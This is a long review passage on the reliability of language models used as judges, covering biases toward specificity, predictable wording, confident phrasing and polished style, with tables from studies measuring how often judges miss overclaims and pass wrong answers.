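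Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested this with 50 questions whose original answers had scored about 9 out of 10. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in eleven ways, each meant to trigger one known bias, and had six judges score the results with a detailed rubric. When an answer gained a wrong or irrelevant reference, GPT-4o's average score fell from 9.12 to 3.94. A factual error lowered GPT-4o's average to 4.00, GPT-5.1's from 9.20 to 3.38, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.96 to 3.22. Padding the answer lowered GPT-4o's average only to 8.78.

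These results are hard to reconcile with a judge that rewards any reference or figure. They also sit oddly with the paper's own method, because Gao and colleagues report that they kept a rewritten answer only if GPT-4o had scored it at least 9, yet GPT-4o then gave some groups of these answers an average of about 4. A change of prompt probably doesn't explain the drop, since they also report that the penalties were similar across prompts. GPT-4 Turbo often missed false statements in the experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues, so the errors planted here may have been easy to spot. The safest reading is that recent judges mark down some false details heavily and that authority bias is not universal.

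In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured specificity directly. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 existing datasets. The judges included Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama models, but no GPT model. Each judge first chose the better answer overall, then compared the two answers on 87 qualities, such as specificity and accuracy, one at a time. The researchers asked about each quality twice, swapping the order of the answers, and used the comparison only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

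They then estimated how much each quality contributed to a judge's overall choices:

P(judge chooses A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if answer A has more of a quality, −1 if answer B does and 0 if the judge gave no consistent verdict. Each w is the weight of that quality, b allows for an overall bias towards one answer, and σ turns the total into a probability.

Always choosing the more specific answer would have matched the datasets' own labels 64.1% of the time. Choosing the more detailed answer would have matched them 63.5% of the time, and choosing the one with the more correct final answer would have matched them 78.8% of the time. The labels record the preferences of people or AI models, or the verdicts of benchmarks, so they show that specific answers tend to win in these datasets, not that the 21 judges favoured them.

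For the judges' own choices, the average size of the weight was 0.585 for specificity, 0.648 for level of detail and 3.944 for correctness of the final answer, on a scale where the average quality has 1. These figures leave out the direction of each weight, so they can't show whether being more specific helped or hurt an answer. They suggest that specificity mattered less than most qualities once the others were taken into account, but this is uncertain because specificity overlaps with detail, depth and informativeness, and the model may have divided the weight among them.

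For one pair of answers about a home workout, all 19 judges in the analysis rated answer B more specific, but eight still preferred answer A. Every judge that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated A more insightful.

### Would predictable wording explain a preference?

One proposed mechanism for a preference is that judges favour text that they find predictable. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity measures how surprising it finds a whole text:

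perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the words that actually appear. Two sentences with invented probabilities show how it works:

- "The drug reduces pain": 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/256, so the perplexity is 4.
- "The drug reduces sciatica": 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/4 × 1/512 = 1/65,536, so the perplexity is 16.

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Common phrases have low perplexity because they appear often in the text used to train models. Names, figures and conditions tend to raise it because a model can rarely predict details such as "12%" or "adults over 60". If judges favor text with low perplexity, generic answers should therefore have an advantage.

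Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, looked for such a link in the SummEval news summaries. They grouped the summaries by the score GPT-4 or human experts gave them and calculated the average perplexity of each group. GPT-4's word probabilities weren't available, so they used those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The table shows the results for two of the four qualities. GPT-4 gave no summary a 1 for coherence.

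| Score | Coherence, GPT-4 | Coherence, experts | Relevance, GPT-4 | Relevance, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 7.03 | 8.42 | 7.53 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 7.53 | 7.14 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 7.33 | 6.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 6.44 | 6.42 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 5.51 | 6.26 |

Experts also gave higher scores to more predictable summaries, perhaps because clumsy writing is hard to predict, but the link was much stronger for GPT-4. GPT-4 even scored summaries higher when the original news article was more predictable, even though the summarising system had no control over the article. Articles whose summaries got a 2 from GPT-4 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those whose summaries got a 5. For the experts the two figures were almost identical, at 7.67 and 7.63.

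The comparison has a statistical weakness. If GPT-4 gave fewer 5s than the experts did, its top group would contain only the most extreme summaries, and its averages would be further apart even if predictability affected its scores no more than theirs. More importantly, the result is a correlation, because Stureborg and colleagues did not rewrite the same summary in more and less predictable words to see whether GPT-4's score changed.

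The researchers also didn't measure vagueness, which is different from predictability. A specific sentence can be easy to predict, like "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level." Vague sentences can be hard to predict, as many of the empty sentences in the profoundness experiment probably were, because they came from websites that combine grand words at random. GPT-4 still overrated them. A summary's details may also become predictable once the judge has read the article, but the researchers calculated perplexity from the summary alone.

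Abassy and colleagues give another reason to doubt that predictability explains everything. They measured the probability that six small models assigned to the endings of generic statements, such as "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes". These probabilities matched human ratings less well than the models' written answers did, so the written answers must have drawn on more than the predictability of the words.

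Researchers would have to vary predictability and specificity separately to test the mechanism properly. For example, they could replace common words with rarer synonyms in one copy of a specific answer, remove the numbers from another copy while keeping perplexity about the same, and compare the judge's scores.

### Do judges reward the look of specificity?

One way to reconcile the two complaints is to suppose that judges reward the look of specificity without checking its substance. Imagine a trial in which 400 adults over 60 with knee arthritis took either a drug or a placebo for eight weeks, and pain fell by 12% more on the drug. A user asks how well the drug works, and a judge sees three answers:

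- **Vague:** "The drug reduces pain in people with arthritis."
- **Correct and specific:** "In adults over 60 with knee arthritis, the drug reduced pain by 12% more than a placebo over eight weeks."
- **False and specific:** the same sentence with 42% in place of 12%.

Different habits of judging lead to different results:

| The judge's habit | Vague against correct | Correct against false |
|---|---|---|
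| Rewards detail and checks it | Correct wins | Correct wins |
| Prefers generic text | Vague wins | Either result is possible |
| Overlooks vagueness but checks facts | Tie | Correct wins |
| Rewards the look of specificity | Correct wins | Tie |
| Overlooks both faults | Tie | Tie |

GPT-4 Turbo's single-answer scores mostly fit the last row, since it usually failed to mark down either vague answers or wrong numbers. Missing the wrong numbers fits the idea that judges don't check details. But its scores for vague answers count against the idea that judges reward details, because if it had been rewarding answers for looking specific, it should have scored the vague ones lower.

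The idea is more plausible for pairwise comparison, where the judge can see from the specific answer what the vague one lacks. GPT-4 Turbo did catch vagueness more often in that mode when the prompt named a criterion. But it also caught most of the wrong numbers, so it was not simply rewarding any figure, right or wrong. Gao and colleagues' results also conflict with the idea, since their judges deducted five or six points for factual errors.

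Cao and colleagues' data offer some indirect support. When two judges both gave a consistent verdict on which answer was more specific, they agreed 91.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% for factual accuracy. When the two judges had chosen different winners, they agreed 89.7% of the time on specificity and 64.2% on accuracy, and both gave a usable verdict in 40.5% of cases for specificity and 14.8% for accuracy. Some of the difference probably arises because judges tend to describe the answer they chose as the more accurate one. Still, specificity seems to be much easier to recognise than accuracy. In the drug example, any reader can see that the second and third answers contain a figure, but a judge without the trial report can't tell whether 12% or 42% is correct unless it already knows the result.

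None of these researchers gave a judge all three kinds of answer to the same questions. Until someone does, it is reasonable to guess that pairwise judges prefer answers that look specific when they have nothing to check them against. That guess doesn't describe well how GPT-4 Turbo scored answers one at a time.

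## Do judges notice when a claim goes further than its evidence?

Judges usually don't notice, according to the experiment that tests this most directly. A generic statement such as "The drug reduces pain" leaves out useful detail, but it may also be an overclaim, meaning that it covers more cases, or is stated more firmly, than its evidence allows. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues turned careful scientific sentences into overclaims and had seven judges grade both versions. On average, the judges changed their verdict for 32% of the overclaims and 5.5% of the harmless edits, so they detected some overclaiming but missed about two cases in three.

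None of the seven judges was GPT-4, and most were small or cheap models. The evidence on GPT models comes from other experiments and is more mixed.

### Why a steady judge can still be useless

Chen and colleagues describe a judge by two numbers, invariance (S) and sensitivity (R):

S = P(J(x) = J(Tx)), where T is an edit that should not change the verdict

R = P(J(x) ≠ J(Tx)), where T is an edit that should change the verdict

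Here x is the original text, Tx is the edited text and J(x) is the judge's verdict on x. S is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and R is the share of meaningful edits that change it. An ideal judge would score 1 on both.

A judge that answers "acceptable" to every text has an S of 1 and an R of 0, because no edit can change its verdict. It would pass any test for bias towards length or formatting but would never catch an error. A judge that reversed its verdict after every edit would have an S of 0 and an R of 1, and one that tossed a coin each time would have 0.5 for both. All three judges are useless, but the average of S and R doesn't distinguish between them because it is 0.5 in each case.

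### Two ways to overclaim

In the sentence "Taken daily, the drug may have reduced pain in some adults over 60 with knee arthritis," replacing "adults over 60" with "adults" widens the scope to include younger people but makes the claim no more confident. Deleting "may have" does not change the scope, but the sentence then states as fact that the drug reduced pain.

Researchers often treat the two kinds of overclaim as one fault. For example, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, trained a model to give each claim in a research paper a single overstatement score. Chen's team asked whether judges catch one kind more often than the other.

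### How the test worked

One model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that each edit changed only the intended feature. Three people then compared the two versions of each sentence, without knowing which was the original, and said whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. An overclaim entered the test only if a majority said the edited version went too far, which left 246 of the 288 overclaims. Pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of all items and were about as consistent on scope as on commitment.

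The researchers kept only 96 of the 190 edits meant to be harmless, and all 96 were changes to formatting, clause order or formality. They dropped both kinds of edit that add length because the annotators could not agree on whether they were harmless. Some of the early padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Even after the researchers removed these phrases, one annotator thought describing something more precisely changed what the sentence claimed. The reported S therefore doesn't measure length bias, and might be lower if it did.

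Each judge graded the sentences one at a time, and the researchers used a cut-off to turn the grades into verdicts. With a cut-off of 2.75, for example, a fall from 4 to 2 changes the verdict, but a fall to 3 doesn't. Moving the cut-off can raise R but lower S, so the researchers compared judges at cut-offs that kept S at 0.90 or higher.

R is a demanding measure because a judge that lowers its grade for an overclaim gets no credit if both grades fall on the same side of the cut-off. Doddapaneni and colleagues counted any drop in score as catching the damage, so their miss rates for GPT-4 Turbo are not directly comparable. R is lenient in one respect, however, because it counts every change of verdict, even one in favour of the overclaim.

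### What the judges missed

| Judge | S | R, all overclaims | R, wider scope | R, firmer commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
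| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

Even the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the overclaims. When it regraded a sentence, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. But its verdict changed after only 8% of the harmless edits, so this noise can't explain most of its R of 0.561.

The two judges with the lowest R had the highest S. GLM-4.7 Flash gave grades so close together that only two cut-offs were usable, and finer grading might have shown it to be more sensitive. The ranking of the judges is therefore less certain than the finding that all of them missed many overclaims.

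The next table shows each type of edit made to the sentence about the drug, and how often the verdicts changed, averaged over all seven judges. The example wording is invented, but the percentages are from the experiment.

| Edit | Example | Number tested | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier (scope) | "some adults" becomes "all adults" | 31 | 44.5% |
| Neighbouring subject added (scope) | "knee arthritis" becomes "knee and hip arthritis" | 25 | 44.5% |
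| Single result made general (scope) | "may have reduced" becomes "may reduce" | 26 | 35.8% |
| Wider population (scope) | "adults over 60" becomes "adults" | 34 | 29.9% |
| Condition removed (commitment) | "Taken daily" disappears | 33 | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added (commitment) | "reduced" becomes "substantially reduced" | 49 | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed (commitment) | "may have reduced" becomes "reduced" | 48 | 21.0% |
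| Harmless change | The clauses change places | 96 | 5.5% |

The judges noticed when a claim had been made broader more often than when it had been stated more firmly, by an average of 12 percentage points. All seven showed this gap, although Llama 4 Scout's was tiny. The researchers had predicted the gap before the test, and it remained when they resampled the original sentences (95% interval 5 to 19 points).

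The division into scope and commitment is debatable. Removing "Taken daily" arguably also widens the scope, since the claim then covers people who take the drug occasionally. If this edit counted as a change of scope, the averages would be 38% for scope and 22% for commitment. After seeing the results, the researchers also found another grouping that explained somewhat more of the variation between edits. A safer conclusion is that these judges were worst at noticing removed hedges and added intensifiers.

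Judges may miss removed hedges partly because nothing in the edited sentence looks wrong. That doesn't explain why they were nearly as bad at catching an added "substantially", which is visible in the text. They may notice such words without treating them as important. In an early version of the experiment, the model that checked the edits rejected all 12 of the verified commitment edits, each time noting the change but calling it unimportant. The researchers then stopped letting this model decide whether an edit made a claim too strong, because the test would have kept only the overclaims that a model could already detect.

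### Overclaims in whole papers

At least two earlier studies measured a judge's sensitivity, although Chen and colleagues write that they know of none. Doddapaneni's team tested GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 on both damaged and harmlessly altered answers. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), Dycke and Gurevych ran a similar test on whole research papers.

Dycke and Gurevych used GPT-4o mini to put faults into 133 published AI papers. It removed the conditions on a finding, restated a correlation as a cause, added an unsupported result to a conclusion, or altered a result so that the conclusion no longer followed. Several automatic reviewers, including one that used GPT-4.1, then reviewed the 391 faulty versions and, for comparison, 540 versions with only superficial changes, such as British spelling or a different layout.

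No reviewer reacted significantly more to the faults than to the superficial changes in its overall score, share of positive comments or number of comments related to soundness. The reviews varied widely even after superficial changes, which could have hidden a small effect. But the measures could detect a clear reaction, because they easily picked out a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the fault and lowered its score.

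The flaws were also limited to a few edits in a long paper, and no human reviewers took the same test. The experiment gives good reason not to rely on these systems to catch overclaims in a paper, but it doesn't show that people would catch more.

### Why good agreement scores did not reveal the problem

Judges miss many overclaims, yet they agree well with people on standard tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a judge can match many of the tests' labels without understanding the answers.

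To check this, they trained simple predictors on public datasets that other researchers use to validate judges. One predictor used only an answer's length. Another used counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and a third used short sequences of characters. Given two answers, the best predictor for each dataset matched the following share of its labels, where guessing would match 50%:

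| Dataset | Labels matched |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

A fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, has no comparable figure because its answers are rated separately. Such clues are hard to remove. RewardBench was designed to stop longer answers from having an advantage, but always choosing the shorter answer would now be right 59.7% of the time.

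These results show that agreement with the labels is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks, but not that judges reach their verdicts the same way the predictors do. The researchers trained each predictor on labels from the dataset they tested it on, while a general-purpose judge usually has no such training. In the two cases where they could test a predictor on a different dataset, it did much worse (κ = 0.157 and 0.109).

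Another, simpler explanation is that these datasets don't identify pairs that differ only in how far a claim goes, so a judge could miss most overclaims and still do well on everything else. The researchers acknowledge that they could not use these datasets to test whether the labels would expose a weakness specifically in judging how far a claim goes.

### Do judges penalise honest uncertainty?

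A judge that ignores missing hedges might also mark down answers that contain them. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test for this, EMBER. The researchers had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I am certain" or "I'm not sure" to existing answers without changing their content. In one part of the test, judges mark each of 2,000 answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect, given a reference answer. The table shows how many of the correct answers written by GPT-4 each judge accepted.

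| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Uncertain phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

GPT-4o rejected many correct answers when they sounded unsure, while GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts hardly changed. On correct answers from another system, Microsoft's New Bing, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell less, from 88.9% to 82.3%. GPT-4 models therefore don't all share a bias against uncertainty when used as judges, at least when they have a reference answer.

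Both models did show the bias when comparing two answers. In a second set of 823 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo chose the correct answer 92.9% of the time when neither answer had an added phrase. That share fell to 86.3% when only the correct answer sounded unsure. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 93.3% to 88.3%.

Some of the penalties may be reasonable. The added phrases included "I don't know", "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "Seems unlikely", which do more than soften a statement, and a strict marker could fairly reject an answer that begins by declining to give one. However, people who marked 100 of the factual answers were about as accurate with the uncertain phrases (87.0%) as without them (87.3%). GPT-4o's accuracy across all of GPT-4's answers, right and wrong, fell from about 91% to 76% when the uncertain phrases were added.

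The effect can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added uncertain phrases to GPT-4o's answers alone, its win rate fell to 22.8%. Warning judges that such phrases may be deceptive, or asking them to reason before answering, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

EMBER treats a hedge as something a judge should ignore, whereas Chen's team expected judges to react when one disappeared. They can both be right, because the judges were answering different questions. "I'm not sure, but the capital of Australia is Canberra" gives the correct capital, so the hedge should not affect a mark for correctness. In a claim about a small drug trial, removing "may" can turn a fair summary into an overclaim. In both experiments, judges made mistakes that favour confident writing,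 but the experiments used different judges.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives a smaller example from job interviews. A candidate who was asked about balancing speed and accuracy replied "I try to find a balance" and explained that getting the solution right came before making it fast. Llama-3.3 70B gave this answer a low mark. Its stated reason was that the answer was too general, which is accurate. The paper treats the low mark as a penalty for tentative wording, but a penalty for vagueness would explain it equally well.

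### Newer judges may reward too many hedges

Some newer judges give lower scores when qualifications are removed. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI models revise paragraphs from computer science papers to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The models often added qualifications that the original paragraph did not support. The researchers then had another model delete only these qualifications, and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to review both versions. Across 144 pairs, the deletions lowered the overall score by an average of 0.82 points out of 10 and the soundness score by 1.12.

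This looks like progress over the judges that missed most of the removed hedges, but a judge should penalise the loss of a hedge only if the claim needs it. Two PhD students checked 60 of the added qualifications, and both considered 36 redundant and only 16 warranted. The AI reviewers therefore seem to have rewarded hedges without distinguishing well between necessary and redundant ones.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the deletions also shortened the paragraphs. The overall score fell by 0.41 when the deletions removed less than 15% of the words and by 1.24 when they removed more than 23%, so some of the penalty may have been for lost content. The reviewers' instructions also defined soundness as whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, which directed their attention to overclaiming.

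### Does asking for accuracy prevent overclaiming?

An instruction to be accurate can make overclaiming worse, at least when a model is writing rather than judging. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. They classed a conclusion as broad if it was a generic statement, used the present tense or recommended an action. Telling the models "do not introduce any inaccuracies" raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with a plain request for a summary (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26).

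The effect differed between models. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

A broad conclusion can still be true. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad even if the summary only changed "was associated with" to "is associated with", and they did not check whether the evidence justified the broader wording. They used the original text as the standard, which is reasonable for a summary. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of full medical articles as in summaries of the same articles that human experts wrote for specialists.

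The cause of the accuracy effect is unknown. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Chen and colleagues propose instead that a request for accuracy leads a model to make narrower claims but state them more firmly. They present this as a result in their abstract, but say in the body of the paper that they have not measured it.

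More recent models did the opposite. When Liao and colleagues asked for a scientifically accurate revision of a paragraph, GPT-5.5, GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5 all added more unsupported qualifications than when they only polished it. Revising a paragraph differs from summarising a paper, so the change may come from the task as much as from the models. Neither experiment tested whether asking for accuracy helps a judge spot overclaims.

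## Why do plausible but wrong answers pass?

Plausible but wrong answers pass for at least two reasons. A judge may give more weight to length and polish than to accuracy, sometimes even after identifying an error. It may also fail to apply its knowledge, and misjudge answers to questions it can answer correctly. There is less evidence for a third explanation, that the judge accepts wrong answers because they are well argued.

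The problem was severe in GPT-4. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo passed 88% of the wrong answers that GPT-4 had written on one kind of task. Judges have since improved a great deal, at least on questions with a checkable answer.

### How often do wrong answers pass?

Doddapaneni and colleagues planted the errors in their test. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, instead collected errors that models had made unprompted. Their collection, ReaLMistake, contains 900 answers that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B gave to three kinds of task:

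- writing and solving a mathematics problem that meets a list of requirements
- checking whether a passage supports every part of a claim
- answering a factual question, or saying that it has no answer because it contains a factual mistake.

Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled the answers, spending about six minutes on each. They found an error in about 62% of GPT-4's answers and 81% of Llama 2's. The researchers then asked various judges whether each answer contained an error, and the table shows the judges' false-accept rates. The experts' figures in each row come from a sample of 35 answers.

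| Task and author of the answers | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem, GPT-4 | 41% | 64% | 18% |
| Claim checking, GPT-4 | 88% | 61% | 5% |
| Faulty questions, GPT-4 | 87% | 74% | 14% |
| Mathematics problem, Llama 2 | 13% | 27% | 3% |
| Claim checking, Llama 2 | 45% | 67% | 0% |
| Faulty questions, Llama 2 | 38% | 87% | 0% |

GPT-4 Turbo rarely raised false alarms, and on every task at least 88% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Some weaker models caught far more errors, but only because they flagged nearly everything. Llama 2 70B, for example, caught 83% of GPT-4's errors in claim checking but flagged a similar share of the correct answers. Small changes to the prompt's wording made little difference to the strongest judges, so unlucky wording doesn't explain why they passed wrong answers.

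GPT-4 Turbo caught more of Llama 2's errors than Claude 3 Opus did on all three tasks, but fewer of GPT-4's errors on two of them. GPT-4 Turbo may tend to make the same mistakes as GPT-4, and so fail to recognize them as errors. This explanation is likelier than GPT-4's errors simply being more subtle, because subtler errors should have been harder for Claude to catch too, and on those two tasks they weren't.

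The size of an error also affects whether a wrong answer passes. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had a person insert false information into highly rated Korean answers, and kept the 54 in which all three reviewers recognised the error. They then read the explanations GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave when scoring these answers, and counted how often each model's explanations identified the error.

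| What the person changed | Answers | GPT-4o noticed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual words | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| A sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| A paragraph's argument or comparison | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 54 | 9 | 9 |

The questions were mainly about Korean culture, so the judges may not have known the facts. But they did better when they saw the original answer next to the altered one. GPT-4o then identified the error in 26 pairs and Claude in 32. They also made up a reason for preferring one answer, GPT-4o in 13 pairs and Claude in 16.

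A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a verdict is right. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, about 66% of the explanations for wrong verdicts still supported the verdict.

### Have judges improved?

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether judges can tell right answers from wrong ones. Its creators had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 pairs contains one right and one wrong answer by the same model, so style should reveal little about which is right. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if it picks a different answer the second time.

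GPT-4o scored 50.9% when it gave only a verdict and 56.6% when it first wrote its own answer. A judge that tossed a coin each time would pick the right answer in both orders in only 25% of pairs, so GPT-4o did better than Tan and colleagues suggest when they describe this as only slightly better than guessing. It was still wrong or inconsistent on nearly half the pairs.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested much newer judges but averaged their accuracy over the two orders. This is more generous because a judge that changes its choice when the order changes gets half a point for that pair instead of none. A judge's score under the old method is at least its new score minus its share of wrong verdicts. It equals that minimum if every wrong verdict comes from a pair where the judge changed its choice. The table gives this minimum for the newer judges.

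| Judge | Right in both orders | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 56.6% | – |
| o1-preview (2024) | 75.4% | – |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (2025) | 80.9% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | at least 40.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning (2026) | at least 68.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning (2026) | at least 86.2% | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning (2026) | at least 89.4% | 94.7% |

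Even on the least favourable assumption, the best 2026 judges beat all the earlier ones. Some of their remaining apparent mistakes may be due to faulty labels in the benchmark. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench, for questions on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official answer. They found many wrong or debatable labels, some inherited from older datasets such as MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions from which JudgeBench takes its 154 knowledge questions.

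However, high scores on JudgeBench don't carry over to every task. *AgentJudgeBench* tests whether judges can tell if an AI agent has used software tools correctly. On its hard cases, judges of every size reached only 77% to 82% accuracy when they had no correct solution to compare with.

### Does style outweigh substance?

GPT-4 sometimes passes answers that are plausible but wrong. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English. In answers about dealing with stress, recommending ten hours' sleep was a minor error and recommending ten cups of coffee a day was a major one.

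GPT-4, another model and 377 crowd workers then compared the versions in pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries compared a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

expected share of wins for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Two versions with the same rating should each win half the time, and a version rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the time. The answers in the table are about 100 words long, except the short one, which is about 50.

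| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

GPT-4 did react to factual errors. Its ratings imply that it would choose a correct answer over an equally long one with several major errors 97% of the time, but would also choose an answer with several minor errors over a short, correct one 65% of the time. It even rated answers with major errors above correct answers in poor English, whereas the experts strongly preferred the correct ones.

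Plausible but wrong answers pass partly because the judges were told to consider helpfulness, relevance and level of detail as well as accuracy. A longer answer with one wrong number may well be more useful than a shorter one without the error. But usefulness is a less convincing reason to pass answers that recommend ten cups of coffee as a treatment for stress.

GPT-4 sometimes pointed out factual errors in the longer answer when explaining its choice, but chose that answer anyway. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes newer examples from the marking of students' mathematics, including two in which the judge named the student's main error but still gave too many marks. Such cases are probably a minority, at least for GPT-4 Turbo. In the experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues, its explanations rarely mentioned a problem in the flawed answers it let pass.

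Son and colleagues tested four reward models, which give an answer a score meant to predict human preference, on 99 pairs of GPT-4o answers to very hard science questions, in both Korean and English. The reward models chose the right answer in only 10% to 27% of pairs. The researchers suggest that the models were too small for such questions, but random guessing would be right about half the time. Something about the wrong answers must have led the models to score them higher, although the test doesn't show whether it was style.

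Newer judges also do worse when the wrong answer looks more impressive. RM-Bench, another set of paired answers, gives right and wrong answers in both plainer and more elaborate styles. Subramanian reports that GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Some of that loss may be reasonable, because Land and Bikel found RM-Bench pairs in which the "right" answer was so brief that its brevity could matter more than the flaw in the other answer.

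### Is judging a different skill from answering?

A language model that can answer a question can't always judge other answers to it. In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo answered 88% of 905 quiz questions correctly but judged other models' answers to them correctly only 80% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 88% on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 87% on those from Google's PaLM 2, but only 64% on those from Vicuna 13B, a small open model that often added new questions to its answers.

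The overall figures include questions that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't answer. A better test is how it marked answers to questions it had answered correctly. The rates below come from the researchers' counts.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 14% |
| PaLM 2 | 84% | 9% |

GPT-4 Turbo passed one wrong answer in five even though it had answered the same questions correctly itself. It also rejected about one right answer in five. There were more right answers than wrong ones to mark, which is why Oh and colleagues found more right answers rejected than wrong answers passed.

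GPT-4 Turbo also accepted 35 of the 45 right answers to questions it had got wrong. That is 78%, almost the same as its 79% on questions it had got right. So it can't simply have been comparing each answer with the one it would have given, though a judge's own knowledge can still affect its marking. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and a model may do so too, which could explain why it showed this behaviour, which the researchers call paradoxical.

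The experiment probably made judging look harder than it is, because the judges had to reply with just a label and couldn't reason first. In Subramanian's results, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it answered immediately and 84.0% when it could reason first.

JudgeBench itself shows a closer match between the two skills. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the questions as well as judge the pairs, and three of them had overall scores within about two points of each other on the two tasks. This is partly by design, since the judging prompt told each model to write its own answer first. The match also hides large differences between subjects:

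| Model and task | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, solving | 58.9% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o, judging | 75.0% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solving | 60.7% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging | 66.1% | 64.3% |

Both models judged mathematics better than they solved it, but were much worse at judging code than at writing it. This may be because a mistake in a mathematical solution often appears in a particular line, while a program can look correct and fail only on an unusual input.

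### Does a wrong answer persuade the judge?

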